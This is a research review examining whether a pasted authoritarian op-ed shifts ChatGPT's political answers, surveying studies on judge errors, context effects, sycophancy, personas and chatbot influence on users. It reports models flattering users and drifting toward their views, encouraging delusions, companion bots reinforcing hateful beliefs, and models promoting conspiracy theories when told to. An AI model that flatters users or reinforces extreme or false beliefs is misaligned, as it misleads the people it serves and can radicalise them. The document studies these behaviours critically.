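Written answers need a judge, and judges make two kinds of mistakes. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of authoritarian answers that the judge correctly flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of other answers that it flags by mistake. If *p* is the real share of authoritarian answers, the judge will flag

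observed rate = *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR

Einwiller and colleagues rearranged this to estimate the real share:

*p* = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose a judge flags 10% of a chatbot's answers as authoritarian, with a false positive rate of 5% and a true positive rate of 85%. The estimated share of authoritarian answers is then (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.85 − 0.05) = 6.25%. In 1,000 answers, about 62 would be authoritarian, and the judge would catch 53 of them. It would also flag 47 of the other 938, so nearly half of its 100 flags would be wrong.

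For written comments, AuAu counted an answer as authoritarian only if three judge models all agreed. This kept false alarms to 3%, but the judges caught only 38% of the authoritarian answers. The formula that corrects for these errors divides by the difference between the two rates, 0.35, which nearly triples any error in the observed rate. The judges flagged only about 11% of GPT-5 mini's written comments, which the formula converts to an overall estimate of 22.5%, with a 95% range of 11.4% to 46.7%.

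The judge for realistic requests made almost no false alarms and caught 58% of authoritarian answers. Einwiller and colleagues measured this on only about 60 answers because they had used the rest of their labeled examples to train the judge. In an early round of labeling, the two human annotators agreed only a little more often than they would have by chance, and they raised the threshold for calling an answer authoritarian before continuing.

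The correction also assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate in every condition. An op-ed could change that rate, because an answer that repeats its angry phrases may look authoritarian even when it rejects the argument. In the example above, suppose the real share stays at 6.25% but the op-ed's language raises the judge's false alarm rate from 5% to 10%. The judge will now flag 14.7% of answers, and a researcher who still corrects for 5% will get an estimate of 12.1%, nearly double the real share. Tick-box answers avoid this problem. Researchers who grade written answers need to measure the judge's mistakes separately with and without the op-ed.

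### Leaders, role models and traditional values

Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, tested eight models, including OpenAI's older GPT-4o, in English and Mandarin. They used 30 statements from the F-scale, the 1950 questionnaire by Adorno and colleagues, and 39 questions about the leader of each of 197 countries. They also asked the models to name role models for 222 nationalities. In English, most models rejected the F-scale's statements on average and preferred democratic leaders. In Mandarin, F-scale scores rose and the models rated authoritarian leaders more favorably. On a scale from 1 to 6, Llama 4 Maverick's agreement that an insult to honor should always be punished rose from 1.33 in English to 3.00 in Mandarin.

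Agreeing is always the authoritarian answer on the original F-scale, so a chatbot that agrees more readily in Mandarin could score higher without any change in its politics. The leader ratings make it less likely that this fully explains the results, since one of those questions is whether the leader evokes fear, and agreeing is unfavorable. Models also often named authoritarian figures as role models, but this is weaker evidence because a chatbot asked for a Libyan role model may simply name a famous Libyan.

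The effect of changing the language is useful for interpreting the NCRI study. Translating a question adds no argument for authoritarianism, but it still changed the answers. This makes comparisons with harmless texts, such as the corn essay, more important.

Ożegalska-Łukasik and Łukasik (2026), in *Artificial Authority*, combined Altemeyer's scale with a questionnaire on whether some groups should dominate others and survey questions about democracy. They found large differences between models, strongly linked to the political culture of the country where the developers worked. Einwiller and colleagues used more questionnaires and more realistic tasks, and found that a model's origin did not predict how authoritarian its answers were. The two studies used different models and measures, so each result may hold for the ones it covers. But if researchers can't agree on which models are more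 authoritarian, NCRI's starting scores for ChatGPT deserve less trust than the change from those scores.

These questionnaires can also score traditional values as authoritarian ones. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave 26 models three political tests. Models that scored as more culturally progressive on the other tests tended to score as less authoritarian on the Political Compass, a popular online quiz (correlation −0.64). The researchers suspect that the quiz partly measures social conservatism and labels it authoritarianism.

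Altemeyer included conventionalism in his scale on purpose, but it can still make the overall score misleading. One of the questionnaires in AuAu has six statements, two for each part of right-wing authoritarianism, with answers from −4 to 4. One of the conventionalism statements is about premarital sex. Suppose a religious op-ed raised ChatGPT's scores on the two conventionalism statements by 3 points each and left the other four unchanged. The average would rise by one point, although ChatGPT would be no more willing to obey leaders or punish troublemakers. NCRI's result would be much more worrying if aggression and submission also rose, which only separate scores for the three parts can show.

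### ChatGPT on the website and through the API

Researchers usually test models through an API, a connection that lets their software send text straight to the model. Most people use the ChatGPT website or app, where OpenAI adds its own instructions and may add filters or switch to another model for sensitive questions. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared the API with the website in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 both ways with 14 opening messages about conspiracy theories, mania and pseudoscience, for a total of 56 conversations. In each one, another model played a troubled user for 20 turns. Research assistants pasted the website messages by hand and graded every reply for good behavior, such as pushing back, and bad behavior, such as flattery or encouraging a delusion.

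GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behavior through the API as on the website. GPT-5 showed somewhat more on the website, but the difference was smaller. Researchers therefore can't use a standard correction to convert API results into website results.

Kirgis and colleagues also compared their API tests from early October 2025 with results from the same 14 openings in mid-August. In August, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much bad behavior as good. In October, under the same model name, it showed far more good behavior than bad. GPT-4o's results hardly changed, so a difference in testing or grading is a less likely explanation for GPT-5's shift.

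The samples were small, the conversations were about delusions instead of politics, and the two human graders agreed only moderately. But grading noise is unlikely to explain a reversal that large, so "GPT-5" did not refer to one fixed system in 2025. Anyone repeating NCRI's study needs to know the dates of its tests and whether the researchers used the website or the API. If the researchers had run all the chats without an article first and all the op-ed chats some weeks later, an unannounced update in between could look like an effect of the op-ed. Alternating the two kinds of chat on the same days would prevent this.

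## Why would one article change a chatbot's answers?

Pasting an op-ed into a chat changes only ChatGPT's context, so any effect on its next answer must come from that change. The effect could come from the op-ed's wording, its authoritarian ideas, what it suggests about the user, or what it suggests about the sort of person who would write it. Each possibility would explain NCRI's result differently.

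- **Continuation:** Models learn to produce text that fits what came before. After an angry page about crushing protests, support for harsh measures fits better than it would in an empty chat. The shift should appear no matter who wrote the op-ed or what the user thinks of it.
- **Agreement:** The op-ed is a clue to the user's opinions, and the model goes along with them. This is sycophancy. The shift should shrink or reverse if the user says the op-ed is awful, and simply stating the user's politics should have a similar effect with no article at all.
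- **Persona:** A persona is a character or viewpoint that a model speaks from, either on instruction or because the context leads it there. After an op-ed, the answers would resemble those of a typical author of such pieces. The shift should therefore reach subjects that the op-ed never mentions, such as premarital sex after an article about protests.
- **Special pull:** Authoritarian content moves models more than other content does. Only this explanation predicts a larger shift after an authoritarian op-ed than after an equally forceful op-ed of another kind.

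More than one of these explanations could be true. A model might continue in an op-ed's tone and also agree with the user who pasted it.

### Is reading enough?

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is one of the closest tests of whether reading alone can shift a model's answers. The researchers asked six models to support or oppose positions in 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control and single-use plastics. They then put up to 80,000 words of conservative or progressive writing in the models' context and asked again. GPT-5 changed 13.5% of its answers and Grok 4 changed 27.2%.

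These figures count changes in both directions, and some may be ordinary variation between attempts. The net change was smaller. At the start, 21.6% of GPT-5's answers were conservative. That share rose by 7.2 percentage points after conservative reading and fell by 1.4 points after progressive reading.

The texts were also far longer than an op-ed, which might run to 800 words. With the conservative texts, more reading generally produced a larger shift. When the models did their own web research, which left mostly short excerpts and summaries in the context, GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its answers. One op-ed should therefore have a fairly small effect, unless a short, forceful argument shifts answers much more per word than a book does.

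Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, found that short arguments can strongly affect a model's answers. The experiment covered 30 disputed historical, political and religious questions, with three to seven arguments for one side of each, all written as single plain sentences. Five models answered each question 50 times, and the study took each model's majority answer as its response. With no arguments, gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, answered "yes" to 13% of the questions. With the arguments listed in a paragraph, it answered "yes" to 60%.

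Even so, most answers across the five models and various formats didn't switch to the side the arguments supported. The wording of the question could also remove the effect. When Cisneros-Velarde stated the opinion and asked the models to confirm it with a yes or no, they almost always stayed neutral.

Cisneros-Velarde then replaced the arguments with ones about a different question. For Llama 3.3 70B, this eliminated the entire 43-point rise in "I agree" answers. If the model had simply become more agreeable, or more likely to match the mood of the context, some of that rise should have remained.

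The experiment doesn't quite support the paper's conclusion that the content of the arguments, rather than sycophancy, changed the chatbot's answers. Someone who lists five arguments against a war probably opposes it, but we can infer little about their view of the war from their arguments against a tax. A sycophantic chatbot would therefore also show a much weaker effect after the swap.

Geng and colleagues seem to have found the opposite about content. They blanked out the 10 to 200 sentences most relevant to each survey question, and the shifts in answers did not consistently shrink. In one analysis of conservative texts, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers both after reading the full texts and after reading them with 200 relevant sentences missing. DeepSeek V3.1's rate fell from 16.7% to 6.7%, but with three texts and ten questions, that probably means two changed answers instead of five.

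The difference is probably due to the length of the texts. A conservative book with its sentences on gun control removed still has thousands of others that reveal its author's outlook, while a handful of one-sentence arguments about a tax reveals no such outlook. An op-ed is in between, so it could affect answers through both its specific arguments and its general viewpoint.

### Essays about Putin

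The most direct evidence for continuation comes from a dispute over whether GPT-4o imitates cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with their beliefs. People who write an essay against their own opinion often move toward what they wrote, especially if they think they chose to write it. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o for this effect in 150 separate chats, in which it wrote 50 essays praising Vladimir Putin, 50 criticizing him and 50 about the normal distribution in statistics.

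The researchers then told GPT-4o that its next task was unrelated and asked it to rate Putin in four areas. They told it to use its "broad knowledge of Putin and the world" and ignore the essay. Its ratings were still 2.2 standard deviations higher after an essay praising him than after the statistics essay, and 1.8 lower after one criticizing him. This shows that telling a model to set earlier text aside may not work, although standard deviations can make a chatbot's shifts look dramatic.

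In a second experiment with 900 chats, the researchers either told GPT-4o which essay to write or gave it an apparent choice. Its ratings moved further when it was given the choice. Lehr had expected some movement, because praise in the context makes further praise more likely, but *ChatGPT mimics human cognitive dissonance in psychological experiments, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) quotes him as saying that the effect of choice "made my jaw drop". He and his colleagues took this effect as a sign that GPT-4o behaves as if it had a self to be consistent with, though they did not claim that it is conscious.

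Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, objected that the words offering a choice are also part of the context. Small changes in a prompt often have odd effects, which can be explained without assuming that the model has a self. They repeated the first experiment in three versions and added chats in which the user supplied the essay. In every version, GPT-4o's ratings moved toward the essay's view of Putin, whether the model or the user had written it. Lehr and his colleagues responded in *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025) that they had new data invalidating this evidence, and rejected the charge that they had treated the model as human.

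The argument about choice matters little for NCRI's study, since nobody offers ChatGPT a choice when pasting an op-ed. The chats with a supplied essay are much more relevant. A drive for consistency can't easily explain a shift toward an essay the user provided. Agreement with the user could, but it is a weaker explanation when GPT-4o wrote the essay itself, because the user had said only that one kind of essay would be more useful. Continuation explains both shifts without extra assumptions.

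It may not account for all of NCRI's result. The essays and the ratings were both about Putin, while an authoritarianism questionnaire covers many subjects that a single op-ed would leave out.

### Agreeing with the user

A model's answers can also shift with no article in the context. For *LLMs are ideological chameleons* (Soares, de Almeida and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the University of Campinas in Brazil wrote pairs of opposing statements on subjects such as welfare, security and the environment. They kept only pairs that a panel of judge models unanimously sorted into left and right. Then they asked 21 models to judge the statements for a left-wing user, a right-wing user and a user whose politics weren't mentioned.

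All 21 models moved toward the user's side, according to *Artificial intelligence acts as an 'ideological chameleon' and may deepen political polarization* (La Banca, 2026), an account from the agency that funded the work. GPT-5 Nano, a small version of GPT-5, was one of the two that moved most. Llama 3.1 8B moved least, and model size alone did not explain the differences. The researchers suspect that training is partly responsible, because companies train models on human judgments of which replies are better, and people may prefer replies that agree with them.

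This is strong evidence that agreement can produce political shifts on its own, but weaker evidence that agreement explains what happens after a user pastes an op-ed. Saying "I am right-wing" clearly states the user's views, but people also paste articles to summarize them for class or because the articles made them angry. ChatGPT would have to infer approval from the pasting itself.

*Echoes of Agreement* (Kaur, 2025) attributes a similar shift to sycophancy, though the setup makes this uncertain. Kaur gave four models the 62 statements of the Political Compass, adding an argument for or against each one, and scored their answers from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). Mistral's average was −0.28 with no argument, 0.79 with supporting arguments and −0.58 with opposing ones. But the prompt introduced "an argument in favour of" or against the claim without attributing it to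 the user, and it asked for the "correct opinion", so a model could reasonably have treated the argument as evidence.

Not every model's answers moved in the direction of the arguments. DeepSeek R1's average agreement with the statements barely changed with supporting arguments. Llama 3.2's rose slightly when Kaur put opposing arguments in the same prompt as the statements, which neither a tendency to agree nor a tendency to continue the text would predict.

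Something similar may happen when people use chatbots to write about politics. On Reddit's largest political forum, comments written with a model's help have tended to echo the viewpoint of the post they answer. Sycophancy could explain this, but so could continuation, because the post is in the context when the model drafts the reply. Hostility on the forum fell over the same period, so a model can apparently reproduce a post's opinion without reproducing its anger.

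In a separate set of tests, Geng and colleagues had another model argue with GPT-5 for ten rounds about moral dilemmas and safety questions. GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its answers after open debate and 72.7% after the other model tried to persuade it with facts, compared with 13.5% after reading. The reading tests used different questions, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but GPT-5 may respond more to someone arguing for a view than to a document containing it. If so, a user who pastes an op-ed and then defends it should see a larger shift than one who only pastes it.

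### Speaking as a character

A language model learns from text by millions of people, and guessing what kind of person wrote a passage helps it predict the next words. As a result, it can imitate many kinds of people. *The Ethics Engine* describes how researchers used this ability by putting an instruction such as "You are an extremely conservative person in the US" before each questionnaire statement. Together with the University of Edinburgh's Neuropolitics Lab, they gave GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Grok the questionnaires by Altemeyer and Costello and collected more than 10,000 answers.

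When given a neutral instruction, the models scored about half as high as typical people on right-wing authoritarianism. When told to answer as an extreme conservative, they scored higher on it than real people with such views, but lower than those people on left-wing authoritarianism. When told to answer as an extreme liberal, some models came close to real people's left-wing authoritarianism scores, but results differed widely between companies' models.

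The models therefore seem to have learned a caricature of the far right. If an op-ed led ChatGPT to play that character, even partly, its scores could rise well beyond anything the op-ed argued for. But the researchers explicitly told the models which character to play, and a pasted op-ed contains no such instruction. Their results show how far a persona can move the scores, but not that an op-ed is enough to trigger one.

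If the researchers gave ChatGPT both questionnaires after each op-ed, comparing the two scores in NCRI's data is a simple way to look for a persona. A far-right character should score high on right-wing authoritarianism and low on the left-wing version. If ChatGPT were only continuing in an angry, punitive tone, a right-wing op-ed might raise both scores, because wanting enemies punished raises the score on either questionnaire. A fall in the score for the opposite ideology would suggest a persona or agreement with the user.

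Most of NCRI's other measures stayed steady, which is slight evidence against the idea that ChatGPT adopted a full persona. If it were convincingly playing an angry columnist, its temperament would presumably change along with its politics. However, the op-ed might lead ChatGPT to adopt only the columnist's opinions.

A study of parking disputes shows how easily people can mistake a chatbot playing a character for a change in the chatbot itself. In *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?* (2026), Vittorio Tantucci and Jonathan Culpeper of Lancaster University used five real arguments that bystanders had filmed and posted on YouTube. At each turn, they gave ChatGPT the transcript so far and asked for "the most plausible response" by the next speaker. Its replies, which included "I swear I'll key your fucking car," became ruder as the disputes went on.

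The researchers had asked ChatGPT what a furious driver would plausibly say next, and a threat to the other driver's car is a decent answer. Euronews (2026) reported that the chatbot can override its safety constraints and strike back at an opponent, but ChatGPT had no opponent. Its rudeness also rose gradually, by roughly one point every 15 turns on a scale where "idiot" scores 3 and "you fucking idiot" scores about 5, and it remained more polite overall than the real people. It often preferred sarcasm and other indirect insults, which appeared in about 27% of its turns, compared with 9% of theirs.

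The study supports the continuation explanation, because the replies grew harsher as the transcript did, even though the request stayed the same. Hostile text alone therefore plausibly contributed to NCRI's face result. The study is much weaker evidence of what ChatGPT would write in its own voice. OpenAI told Euronews that the conversations used GPT-4o, which is no longer available.

### Does authoritarian text pull harder?

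If authoritarian content did have the strongest effect on ChatGPT, as Horder reports, ChatGPT may be especially susceptible to it, but another likely explanation is where its answers started. When a chatbot already rejects nearly every authoritarian statement, its agreement with them can rise a lot but can hardly fall.

Geng and colleagues' figures for GPT-5 show how much this can matter. The shift after conservative reading (7.2 points) was about five times the shift after progressive reading (1.4 points), which looks like a special weakness for conservative texts. But only 21.6% of GPT-5's answers were conservative at the start, so 78.4% could move to the right and 21.6% to the left. As a share of the available room, the shifts were

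7.2 / 78.4 = 9.2% and 1.4 / 21.6 = 6.5%

Dividing by the room left on the scale removes most of the fivefold difference. Geng and colleagues also say the progressive starting point is the likely reason for the difference. The correction is crude, since answers near the end of a scale may be harder to move for other reasons, but any comparison between authoritarian and moderate op-eds needs one like it.

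*German Voter Personas Can Radicalize LLM Chatbots via the Echo Chamber Effect*, by Bleick, Feldhus and colleagues, has the same problem. The researchers gave chatbots German-language biographies of voters and politicians and found that the chatbots' answers echoed the politics of the person described. Biographies of people from some parties, including the far-right Alternative für Deutschland, had more influence than others. This is the best hint from outside the NCRI study that authoritarian views influence chatbots more than other views do. But if the chatbots started further from that party than from the others, they had more room to move toward it. Far-right politics is also not the same as authoritarianism, and a biography works quite differently from an op-ed.

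Other results give little sign that models shift more readily toward authoritarian views than away from them. In the first Putin experiment, essays praising Putin raised GPT-4o's ratings by 1.04 units on a standardized scale, and critical essays lowered them by 1.03. In the larger experiment, praise had roughly 15% more effect than criticism. Praising Putin doesn't necessarily mean defending authoritarian rule, but if models shifted much more readily toward it, the gap would probably be larger.

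Kaur lists the statements on which models changed their answers most readily. They include the claim that society must have "people above to be obeyed and people below to be commanded", and a statement about charity and social security that has nothing to do with authoritarianism. Kaur also lists statements on which models hardly changed their answers, including the claim that accepting discipline is the most important thing for children to learn. In the Brazilian study, answers on public safety and the economy depended heavily on the user's politics, while answers on justice and democratic institutions were more stable. The researchers suspect that companies train models to be especially careful about democracy. If this is right, some authoritarian ideas may be harder than average to elicit.

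None of these experiments compared authoritarian op-eds with equally forceful op-eds of other kinds. Continuation and agreement could together produce a result like NCRI's, and the evidence for them is much stronger than the evidence for a special pull toward authoritarian views.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Researchers could test all four explanations at once by varying the text and the user's attitude to it. They would need three kinds of text, matched for length and forcefulness: authoritarian op-eds, moderate op-eds and non-political pieces, such as an angry review of a plumber. A moderate op-ed can be angry too, for instance about a government that ignores the courts.

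The user would share each text and call it exactly right, call it terrible, or make no comment. ChatGPT would then answer questions that the user describes as a separate matter, in a new chat each time with memory off. Some chats would leave out the text to provide the starting scores.

To deal with the starting-point problem, the researchers could measure each op-ed's effect with a set of statements expressing that op-ed's position, chosen so that the model agrees equally with both sets beforehand. If its agreement averages 3 out of 7 on each set, the two op-eds have equal room to raise it. All the chats would also include the authoritarianism questionnaires, so that the plumber review is tested on the same questions as the op-eds.

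| Explanation | Forceful moderate op-ed | Furious plumber review | Authoritarian op-ed that the user calls terrible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | As large a shift as the authoritarian op-ed, toward its own position | Perhaps harsher answers about punishment | Much of the shift remains |
| Agreement | As large a shift | No political shift | The shift disappears or reverses |
| Persona | As large a shift | Little political shift | Some of the shift may remain |
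| Special pull | A smaller shift | No political shift | Depends on what else is at work |

The user's disapproval is also part of the text the model processes, so it could weaken the op-ed's effect even without sycophancy. Researchers could check this with extra chats in which the user says a neighbor called the op-ed terrible. If the neighbor's opinion reduces the shift as much as the user's does, the negative words are probably responsible. If only the user's opinion reduces it, the model is agreeing with the user.

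To test whether an op-ed makes ChatGPT adopt a persona, the researchers could ask about subjects the op-ed doesn't cover. After an op-ed about protests, they could ask about premarital sex, school discipline and immigration. A tendency to agree with the user might shift these answers too, because a user's view on protests is a clue to their other views. The researchers could therefore use chats in which the user calls the op-ed terrible. If ChatGPT still moves toward the opinions typical of someone who would write the op-ed, a persona is a better explanation than agreement with the user.

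The experiment would also need many texts. Suppose the researchers use 20 of each kind and run each combination of text and comment 10 times, which takes 1,800 chats per model plus the ones without a text. If shifts vary as much as in the earlier example (0.5 points between texts and 0.5 between runs), the difference between authoritarian and moderate op-eds has a standard error of

√[2 × (0.25 / 20 + 0.25 / 200)] ≈ 0.17 points

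The experiment could then reliably detect only a fairly large special pull, perhaps half a point. Comparing approval with disapproval is much easier because the same texts appear in both conditions, so differences between the texts largely cancel out. The standard error for that comparison would be about 0.05 points if the user's comment had a similar effect on every text. Measuring a special pull more precisely would take more op-eds, and 80 of each kind would cut its standard error to about 0.08 points.

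The researchers would also have to repeat the whole experiment on several models. Grok 4 changed twice as many answers as GPT-5 after reading the same text, and the mix of causes could vary as much as the size of the shift.

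## Could this make users more extreme?

The fear that ChatGPT could radicalize people combines three claims. The first is that its answers shift toward what the user shares. The second is that reading those answers shifts the user's own views. The third is that these shifts reinforce each other, so even a mildly angry user and a mildly agreeable chatbot become extreme. Every test Horder describes was on ChatGPT, and none measured how reading its answers affects people. The NCRI study is therefore evidence only for the first claim.

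Even if an op-ed shifts ChatGPT's answers, the direction they push a user would depend on the user's own views. Suppose an op-ed raises ChatGPT's agreement with banning a protest from 2 to 3 on a seven-point scale. If people tend to move toward what they read, the chat would still pull a user at 6 down, but less strongly than before. It would push a user at 2, who pasted the op-ed to summarize it for a class, up slightly. NCRI's result could therefore be correct, and ChatGPT could still moderate most of the people who share authoritarian op-eds because they like them.

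### What chatbots tell people with extreme views

John Burn-Murdoch, a data journalist at the Financial Times, found a moderating pattern of this kind in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, which used tens of thousands of survey responses to test how the main chatbots steer conversations about politics. Grok steered them toward the center-right, while OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek steered them toward the center-left. The chatbots pushed most people slightly to one side, but on average they pushed hardliners on both the left and the right toward the middle, even when the chatbot had information about the user's politics.

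That finding is about the direction of the conversation, and a user can argue with a chatbot throughout and still leave with the same opinion. Information that a user is conservative is also a different input to the chatbot from a furious conservative op-ed.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism, tested ten AI systems on antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants in *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026). Two analysts played users who were curious about such ideas, already believed them, or were thinking of acting on them. Both analysts started with the same two messages and then improvised, for up to ten messages per conversation. They scored the 1,800 replies for risk from 1 (none) to 5 (critical). A score of 4 or more meant that the reply clearly reinforced harmful beliefs.

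| System | Average risk | Replies scoring 4 or more, out of 180 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Arya (Gab) | 4.2 | 162 |
| Nomi | 2.2 | 22 |
| Replika | 2.2 | 6 |
| Gemini | 1.9 | 14 |
| Llama (Meta AI) | 1.8 | 3 |
| Character.ai | 1.6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 1.4 | 2 |
| ChatGPT | 1.4 | 0 |
| Grok | 1.3 | 2 |
| Claude | 1.1 | 0 |

This test used ChatGPT 5.1, which OpenAI released between the two models that NCRI tested. In 72% of its replies, it refuted the user's claim and added detailed guidance or sources of help, and it never encouraged the user to go further. This doesn't contradict NCRI's findings, because companies train their models heavily against open hatred, and an op-ed calling for order in the streets may not trigger the same safeguards.

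Nomi, Replika and Character.ai are companion apps, which offer friendship or romance instead of help with tasks. Their average risk was 2.0, compared with 1.5 for the mainstream general-purpose chatbots. Dukić and colleagues suggest that building rapport makes a system less likely to challenge its user. However, they had given the companions traits including "judgement-free", "edgy" and "loyal", which may partly explain the gap, since a loyal, edgy friend is presumably more likely to go along with a rant.

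Risk also rose as conversations went on. Excluding Arya, the average rose from 1.6 for the first reply to 2.1 for the tenth. ChatGPT's rose by 0.3, Claude's didn't change and Nomi's rose by 1.5. Lena Slachmuijlder's *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* describes one chat about feminism in which Nomi ended up writing "I will no longer defend feminism."

The average rise is less alarming than it sounds, because a score of 2 means mild engagement with no endorsement. The analysts also had instructions to press harder wherever a system made a concession, so the later messages may have been tougher. Repeating the tests with a fixed script would show how much of the rise came from the length of the conversation.

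Slachmuijlder points out that the ISD researchers evaluated replies, not changes in people. The delusion tests by Kirgis and colleagues have the same limit because a model played the user.

### Chatbots that agree with the user

Steve Rathje and colleagues did measure people's opinions, in three experiments with 3,285 participants. They report the results in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the set-up in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*.

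In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short chat with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to affirm their views, and another with a chatbot instructed to question them. A third group discussed gun control with the default GPT-4o, and a fourth talked about owning cats and dogs. Everyone rated how much they agreed with gun control and how certain they were, both before and after the chat. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

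People became more extreme and more certain after talking to the affirming chatbot, and less so after talking to the questioning one. Participants preferred the affirming chatbot and considered it unbiased, but saw the questioning one as highly biased. This is direct evidence that a chatbot can make people more extreme by agreeing with them. But an instruction to affirm everything the user believes is much stronger than a pasted op-ed, and Hedrih gives no separate result for the chatbot without instructions, the one most like ordinary ChatGPT.

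In the third experiment, some versions of an agreeable chatbot gave participants facts supporting their side, while others only told them they were right. The change in attitudes came mainly from the one-sided facts, whereas the validation made the chat more enjoyable.

When ChatGPT agrees with a statement on NCRI's questionnaire, it doesn't give anyone any facts. If it then selected evidence that favored the op-ed's side whenever the user asked about crime or protests, it would be doing what Rathje and colleagues found to make people's views more extreme. The questionnaire scores can't show whether ChatGPT selects evidence this way.

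A fourth experiment, by another group, contradicts part of this. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, 1,968 people chatted with GPT-4, which was instructed to strengthen their views on issues such as housing, immigration and economic policy, to weaken those views, or to talk about something non-political. The chats meant to weaken people's views made them less confident in their beliefs for up to 21 days, while those meant to strengthen views had no detectable effect.

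GPT-4 is an older model and may have been worse at finding facts its users didn't already know. People who were already confident also had little room to become more so. Evidence from outside politics slightly favors Rathje's side. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes two studies with 1,604 people, who either read a chatbot's response to an imagined dispute or discussed a real dispute of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who got sycophantic replies were more convinced they were right.

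### Chatbots that try to persuade

The largest effects come from chatbots told to change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with ordinary people, champion debaters and professional canvassers in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the political experiments, participants rated a British policy position on a 100-point scale, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes and rated it again. Debaters who had researched the topics in advance moved people 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did, and the models moved people 4.6 points more than those debaters. In a separate experiment, a model was more than three times as effective as canvassers at getting people to donate to charity.

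The models seem to have been more persuasive than the debaters because they made more claims. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human typing speed and message length, they made about 12 and only tied with the debaters, who had received coaching by then. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. Together with Rathje's third experiment, this suggests that a chatbot's influence depends more on the information it supplies than on how warmly it agrees.

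When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In an earlier experiment, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month.

A chatbot can also persuade people without making them more extreme. Someone who strongly opposes a policy before the chat and is neutral afterward has shifted a lot but become more moderate. The researchers chose which positions the models argued for regardless of what participants already believed, so the average shift is weak evidence of whether participants became more extreme.

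ChatGPT isn't told to persuade the person who pastes in an op-ed, so a closer comparison is a chatbot that has a political lean and is just answering questions. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested this. People moved toward a side when the researchers told models to argue for it, but models that simply informed people had no detectable effect. The estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

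*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested covert influence over a much longer period. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, an ordinary chatbot, or an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert arguing shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points.

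This is the best evidence that a slant in a chatbot's everyday answers does little to its users. There are two reasons not to apply it directly to pasted op-eds. First, the covert chatbot could argue its position only when economic policy came up, and people may rarely ask about that, while someone who pastes a political op-ed has already raised the subject. Second, the chatbot argued against its users' views, and people may resist such arguments but still welcome ones that support what they believe.

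Tadepalli (2026) makes a broader argument for calm in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* Every campaign and intelligence agency now has access to highly persuasive models, yet Tadepalli finds no evidence of them persuading people outside experiments. That is somewhat reassuring about election campaigns, whose results are public, but less so about private chats, because a user who became more extreme over several months would leave hardly any trace for a researcher to find.

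### Chatbots that argue back

Chatbots can also make people less extreme. In *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel (2026) ran two experiments with 1,035 American adults. Chatbots argued against participants' most polarized views, on topics such as gun regulation and aid to Ukraine. Afterward, these participants held less extreme views than people who had chatted about something non-political. Extreme answers tend to soften when people repeat a test, and the comparison group accounts for this.

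One version was firm and direct, and another was more accepting of different views and asked questions. The more accepting version also made people warmer toward their political opponents and more willing to talk to them again. This may partly solve the problem that people dislike chatbots that challenge them. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports an even larger effect from an American trial, a 20-point fall in polarization that lasted a month.

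Facts also seem to be the main reason that chats with a model can reduce belief in conspiracy theories. In *Just the Facts* (2026), chats in which a model gave relevant facts and counterarguments, with no instruction to persuade, reduced that belief by about 12 points. The effect was much weaker when the researchers told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. Several models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, but GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote the theories.

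GPT-5.2 is one of the two models in which NCRI reported authoritarian shifts, and both results can be right. A model can easily recognize and refuse an instruction to promote a falsehood, but a gradual change in how it answers questions about order and punishment involves no such instruction and may involve no false statements.

### How the experiments differ

The results look inconsistent until the designs are side by side:

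| Experiment | Who raises the subject | What the chatbot does | Contact | Change in users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rathje and colleagues | Researchers | Affirms or questions the user's view | One short chat | More extreme after affirmation, less after questioning |
| *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* | Researchers | Tries to strengthen or weaken the user's view | One chat | Less confident after weakening, no change after strengthening |
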